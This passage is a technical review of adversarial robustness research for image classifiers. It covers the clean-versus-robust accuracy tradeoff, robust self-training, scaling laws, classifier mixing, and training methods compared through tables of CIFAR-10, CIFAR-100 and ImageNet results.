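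*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that extra training examples can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, even when the examples are correctly labelled. Its example is a linear model with three weights, trained on a single point, $(0,0,1)$. Many sets of weights fit this point, and training finds the one with the smallest norm.

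Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$. Training on the single point gives $(0, 0, 1)$, which is wrong only in the first weight. Now add the point $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight is now wrong too. If ordinary inputs vary ten times as much (in variance) along the second feature as along the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to

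$$1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75.$$

With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit them all, and there would be no error. Adversarial training also adds examples the network has to fit, so it may lower clean accuracy in a similar way. Consistent with this explanation, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

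Tsipras and colleagues had observed the opposite. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. The two results may describe different stages of one process. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and others in which the accuracy loss from weak attacks first grows with the amount of data and then disappears, while the loss from strong attacks remains.

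### Telling a better trade-off from a different one

A developer can always recover clean accuracy by training against weaker attacks. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, give the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different budgets:

| Training budget | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 0.00 |
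| 1/255 | 93.09 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 |

These networks are all points on the same trade-off curve. A new method improves the trade-off only if, at the same robustness, it gives higher clean accuracy than adjusting the budget would. Some well-known methods may not meet this standard. According to Hou and Liu, earlier work found that plain adversarial training could match the trade-offs of TRADES with only a change in the training budget.

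### More images and larger networks

Extra data improves the trade-off. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust network on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for their linear model, this method's clean error is never higher than that of ordinary training, and that the robust error is no higher than the clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and correct labels on the original examples.

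They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Extra images | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

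With PGD, the extra images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. Some of the robustness gain may reflect a weak baseline, because Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% robust accuracy in a similar test just by stopping PGD training early. The method also doesn't remove the loss in clean accuracy, since robust self-training with PGD is 4.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary self-training on the same extra images.

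The loss also depends on the kind of attack. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, robust training without extra images raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training reached 75.1% under attack and 95.8% on clean images.

Later work replaced collected images with generated ones, which are available in much larger numbers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images. They found that the loss on test images followed the formula

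$$L \approx \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. $E$ is the part of the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Both $B$ and $E$ are smaller when the generated images are more realistic.

The formula helps a developer divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training images. With realistic images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much computation calls for roughly three times as many weights and three times as many images. By this standard, the previous record-holding network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more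 images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about one point, to 71.59%.

Their best network, trained on 500 million images, now leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10. It is 8.8 points more accurate than the 2019 TRADES network on clean images and 20.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack, so larger networks and more data have improved both measures.

Further gains from scale alone will require far more computation. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their best network needed. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes that training methods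 and network designs do not improve.

### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what the image shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

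Assuming people would also have recognised all the attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The study is small, and the raters knew what it was about. The adjusted figure also favours the network, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it got wrong. People may also have been unable to recognise some of the images it got right. The share of invalid images probably also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people than images made to fool an ordinary one.

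Even so, the finding weakens the argument from the distance between classes. The closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.212 apart, but a change of 0.031 was sometimes enough to make a horse look like something else. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the dataset, which contains only some of the images that people would call a horse. The edge of that larger set can be much closer to a particular photograph than the nearest training image of another class. Images near the edge resemble the example in which the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. If a perturbation crosses the edge during training, the developer is teaching the network a wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that this happens.

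### Mixing a robust and a vanilla classifier

A developer can combine a robust network with a more accurate vanilla one, but it is hard to decide which to trust on each image. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

Their method gives the vanilla network's chosen label a probability of 1 and averages this with the robust network's probabilities, using weights of $1-\alpha$ for the vanilla network and $\alpha$ for the robust one. If the networks choose different labels, the method uses the robust network's label only when the robust network's probability for it exceeds its probability for the vanilla network's label by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the required gap is about 0.67. The method therefore uses the robust network's label if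 that network gives it 90% and the vanilla network's label 5%, but not if it gives them 50% and 40%.

Before mixing, the method transforms the robust network's scores to make confident predictions more confident and doubtful ones less confident. Choosing the transformation's three settings requires attacking 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 on one graphics card, and then searching for a few seconds. Neither network needs retraining.

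The table compares the mixture with its robust network alone. Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack to target the combined system:

| Dataset | Clean, mixed (%) | AutoAttack, mixed (%) | Change in clean | Change in robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19 | 69.71 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08 | 41.80 | +7.9 | −0.9 |
| ImageNet | 81.48 | 58.50 | +2.6 | −1.1 |

On CIFAR-100, this is a much better trade-off than lowering the training budget usually gives. The mixture is right more often than the robust network alone unless attackers alter at least about 90% of the images, or about 59% on CIFAR-10. The developer can also change $\alpha$ later to favour accuracy or robustness, but this only selects another point on the mixture's own trade-off. The main drawback is having to run both networks, although this can add as little as 25% to the computation if the vanilla network is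 small.

### Changing what training asks for

Several recent methods relax the requirement that a network treat a clean image and its attacked version alike. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested networks trained by four methods on CIFAR-10 and found that an attack on a given image usually defeated all four networks or none. Up to 40% of the attacked images defeated all four. They concluded that requiring the same label for clean and attacked images is too strict.

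Their solution is to add a dummy class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 classes instead of 10. During training, clean images are labelled mainly as the real class and attacked images mainly as its dummy, with some weight on the other class in each pair. When the network is in use, a simple rule converts "dummy cat" to "cat". They report that this raised both clean and robust accuracy for all four training methods.

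Some images may be hard for any network trained on the same data, so the shared failures do not show that the labels are the cause. Converting the dummy classes back also leaves the final classifier with the same ten possible answers, so any limit that comes from the task still applies. A fair test must attack the whole system, including the conversion. Otherwise, the attack may only move an image from "cat" to "dummy cat", which does not change the final answer.

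Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much a PGD-trained network's scores changed under attack and found that they changed less on images where the attack succeeded. They therefore question another common assumption, that networks fail on hard images because they have not learned to ignore the perturbations. They argue that training pushes too hard for identical scores on clean and attacked images, which leaves the decision boundary too close to the hard images. Their method instead encourages the scores to change steadily along the path from the clean image to the attacked one, so that half the change has occurred by the halfway point. But an image that starts near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so the measurement does not prove that too much consistency is the cause.

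Wang, Ye and colleagues took this idea further in *Robust Alignment* (April 2026). They studied images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected robustness, and choosing a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for these images. It also makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping, and attacks both. The network is trained so that its prediction for a blend of the two attacked versions matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones.

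The table compares these methods on a PreActResNet-18. ReBAT is an earlier method that tries to keep the attack and the network's training in balance, and the robust alignment result builds on it:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 83.50 | 49.89 | 57.26 | 25.83 |
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | 56.13 | 27.60 |
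| Steady change in scores (2025) | 82.27 | 50.75 | 56.43 | 27.63 |
| Robust alignment (2026) | 82.76 | 51.65 | 56.92 | 28.08 |

The 2025 method is at most 0.3 points ahead of ReBAT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Robust alignment improves on ReBAT by 0.5 to 0.9 points in every column, so it seems to improve the trade-off slightly. It is more robust than PGD and averaged weights but less accurate on clean images. All these gains are small compared with those from extra data.

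Wang, Ye and colleagues rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy. This suits a developer who expects attacks on half of all inputs. If attacks are rare, PGD with averaged weights is the better choice in this table.

### One network for a range of budgets

Hou and Liu's method, published in September 2026, gives the network the attack budget as an additional input. A small added module, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%, uses the budget to rescale and shift the network's internal features. During training, the developer picks a random budget for each attack and gives the network the same budget. One network can then replace several networks trained for different budgets.

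The table compares it with networks trained separately for each budget. The attacks are 20-step PGD, and the network receives the correct budget each time:

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Separate networks | 95.09 | 79.28 | 65.51 | 43.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One network | 93.85 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
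| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | Separate networks | 69.84 | 54.41 | 47.58 | 39.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | One network | 68.48 | 54.03 | 42.02 | 21.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the single network matches or beats the separate ones under attack and loses only 1.2 points on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, it is nearly 18 points worse at the largest budget.

The two accuracies in the CIFAR-10 row come from different settings of the same network. Clean accuracy is 93.85% when the network is set for no attack, and robust accuracy is 45.16% when it is set for an attack of 8/255. The network can't reach both at once, because the developer has to choose a setting before knowing whether an image has been altered. The method therefore mainly makes it easier to move along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. This is useful if the threat changes in a way the developer can see, for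 example when a service starts accepting images from the public.
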